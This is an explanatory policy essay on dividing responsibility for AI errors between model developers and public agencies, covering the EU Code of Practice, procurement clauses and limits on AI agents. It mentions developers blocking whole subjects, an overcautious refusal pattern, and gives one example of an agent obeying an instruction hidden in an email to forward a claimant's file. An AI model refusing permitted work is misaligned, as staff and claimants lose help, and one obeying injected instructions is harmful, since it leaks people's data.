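The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers who follow the whole Code keep documentation on their models and give information to companies that build on them. This could help an agency complete the parts of an impact assessment that cover the model.

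The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and the largest risks, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Developers must write down the principles a model should follow, their order of priority and the topics it should refuse. The chapter does little about smaller errors, such as a wrong date in a housing summary.

Contracts can deal with more ordinary problems. In March 2025 the Australian government published model clauses for buying AI systems and services in which the seller may use AI, according to *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the government's legal service. The DTA later added a template for ready-made AI sold as a cloud service. Socitm's policy requires suppliers to tell the council about significant changes to a model, so the council would know to repeat its tests.

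The table separates what a company can do for all its customers from what depends on each agency.

| Risk | What the maker or seller can do | What depends on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Train the model to make fewer | Whether staff check answers, and against what |
| Stereotypes or political slant | Measure and reduce them across many subjects | Whether its own decisions treat similar people alike |
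| A new version of the model | Give notice and keep the old version available | Whether it repeats its tests |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Secure the service and limit what it stores | Which files it connects, and who can ask about them |
| Choosing suspects with a tool approved for summaries | Forbid or filter the use for every customer | Whether staff do it, and what happens to the people named |

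### Who should carry the duty?

The case for making the developer responsible is that only the developer can change the model. The council can reword a prompt, but it can't retrain a model that leaves out important facts. When the developer fixes the model, the fix reaches every customer. A small council also lacks the staff to test a model thoroughly and the bargaining power to demand changes.

But the maker doesn't know that an official will pass a list of names to investigators. If it were responsible for every use, it would probably block whole subjects to protect itself. Microsoft's filter against evaluating employees already has similar side effects.

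The agency knows what the decision is, has legal power over the claimant, chooses the data, and can test the assistant on its own cases. A claimant who has been wronged also needs a public body to hold responsible, rather than a software company in another country. Socitm takes this position, and its template policy keeps the organisation responsible for decisions made with a supplier's tool. But assessing each use takes time, and staff go without the tool until the assessment is finished.

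*Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a draft guide from the Government Digital Service, tells UK officials that they are responsible for any content or decisions they make using AI. Supporters of individual responsibility argue that the user knows exactly what they asked and can start work without waiting for a use case to be approved.

Slow approval can waste staff time and harm the public. If 1,000 staff would each save half an hour a week with an assistant, a six-month wait for approval loses 13,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. Claimants can wait longer while staff do by hand what an assistant could have drafted. The Spanish doctors diagnosed better with an assistant, so withholding a good tool can also mean missed diagnoses. Withholding it may not even prevent the risk, because some staff will use their personal accounts instead.

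This is a serious argument that people who write safeguards tend to underrate, but it has two weaknesses. First, the time savings go to staff, while the errors mostly affect claimants and patients, who had no say. Second, individual users see too few answers to learn how reliable a tool is. Someone who reads 30 answers a month from an assistant with a 2% rate of serious errors will see one about every seven weeks, and may not notice it.

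Much of the dispute comes from treating all errors as one problem. A long-standing idea in the economics of law is to give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. On that basis, the model's maker should reduce invented facts and announce new versions, and the agency should decide which purposes need its approval. An official who uses the model to draft an email can be responsible for it, because they can read it and see whether it is right. They can't tell whether a list of suspected fraudsters is right, so making them responsible for it gives the people on the list very little protection.

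When the duty is split, each party may assume another has done the checking. Contracts therefore need to state who tests the finished assistant with every party's instructions in place.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out. It might open a file, update a record and send a letter, whereas a chat assistant would only write the letter. Socitm warns that agents may need controls beyond those in its template. Some agencies are already trying AI agents, including Australia's Department of Social Services, which was piloting Microsoft's Copilot agents by July 2026.

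In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to decide at the start which tools and data an agent can access and how much it may do by itself. It also advises them to decide when a person must approve an action, to test and monitor the agent, and to train the people who use it.

Software other than the model enforces limits like these, whereas approving the council's assistant for summaries relies on staff to keep to that purpose. If an agent's account can only read one household's file and save drafts, the agent can't stop a payment, whatever anyone types and however badly the model misunderstands the request. The limit also applies to uses the council didn't foresee, without further work.

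Permissions control which actions an agent can take, not whether those actions are justified, so an agent allowed to open fraud investigations can still open one into the wrong person. Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read and send email might follow an instruction hidden in a stranger's message and forward a claimant's file.

Approval points have the same problems as human review. If an agent asks for permission a hundred times a day, staff will soon approve its requests without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are serious or hard to undo, such as ending a benefit or deleting a record.

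Permissions also do little to prevent harm that comes from text alone. An agent that has permission to read case files so it can summarise them needs no further permission to name suspects. IMDA therefore still tells organisations to consider which uses are suitable for an agent, as well as what it can access. A council might let an agent draft letters that end people's benefits but require an official to send them. The agent couldn't end anyone's benefits by itself, but the council would still have to decide whether it should draft the letters.
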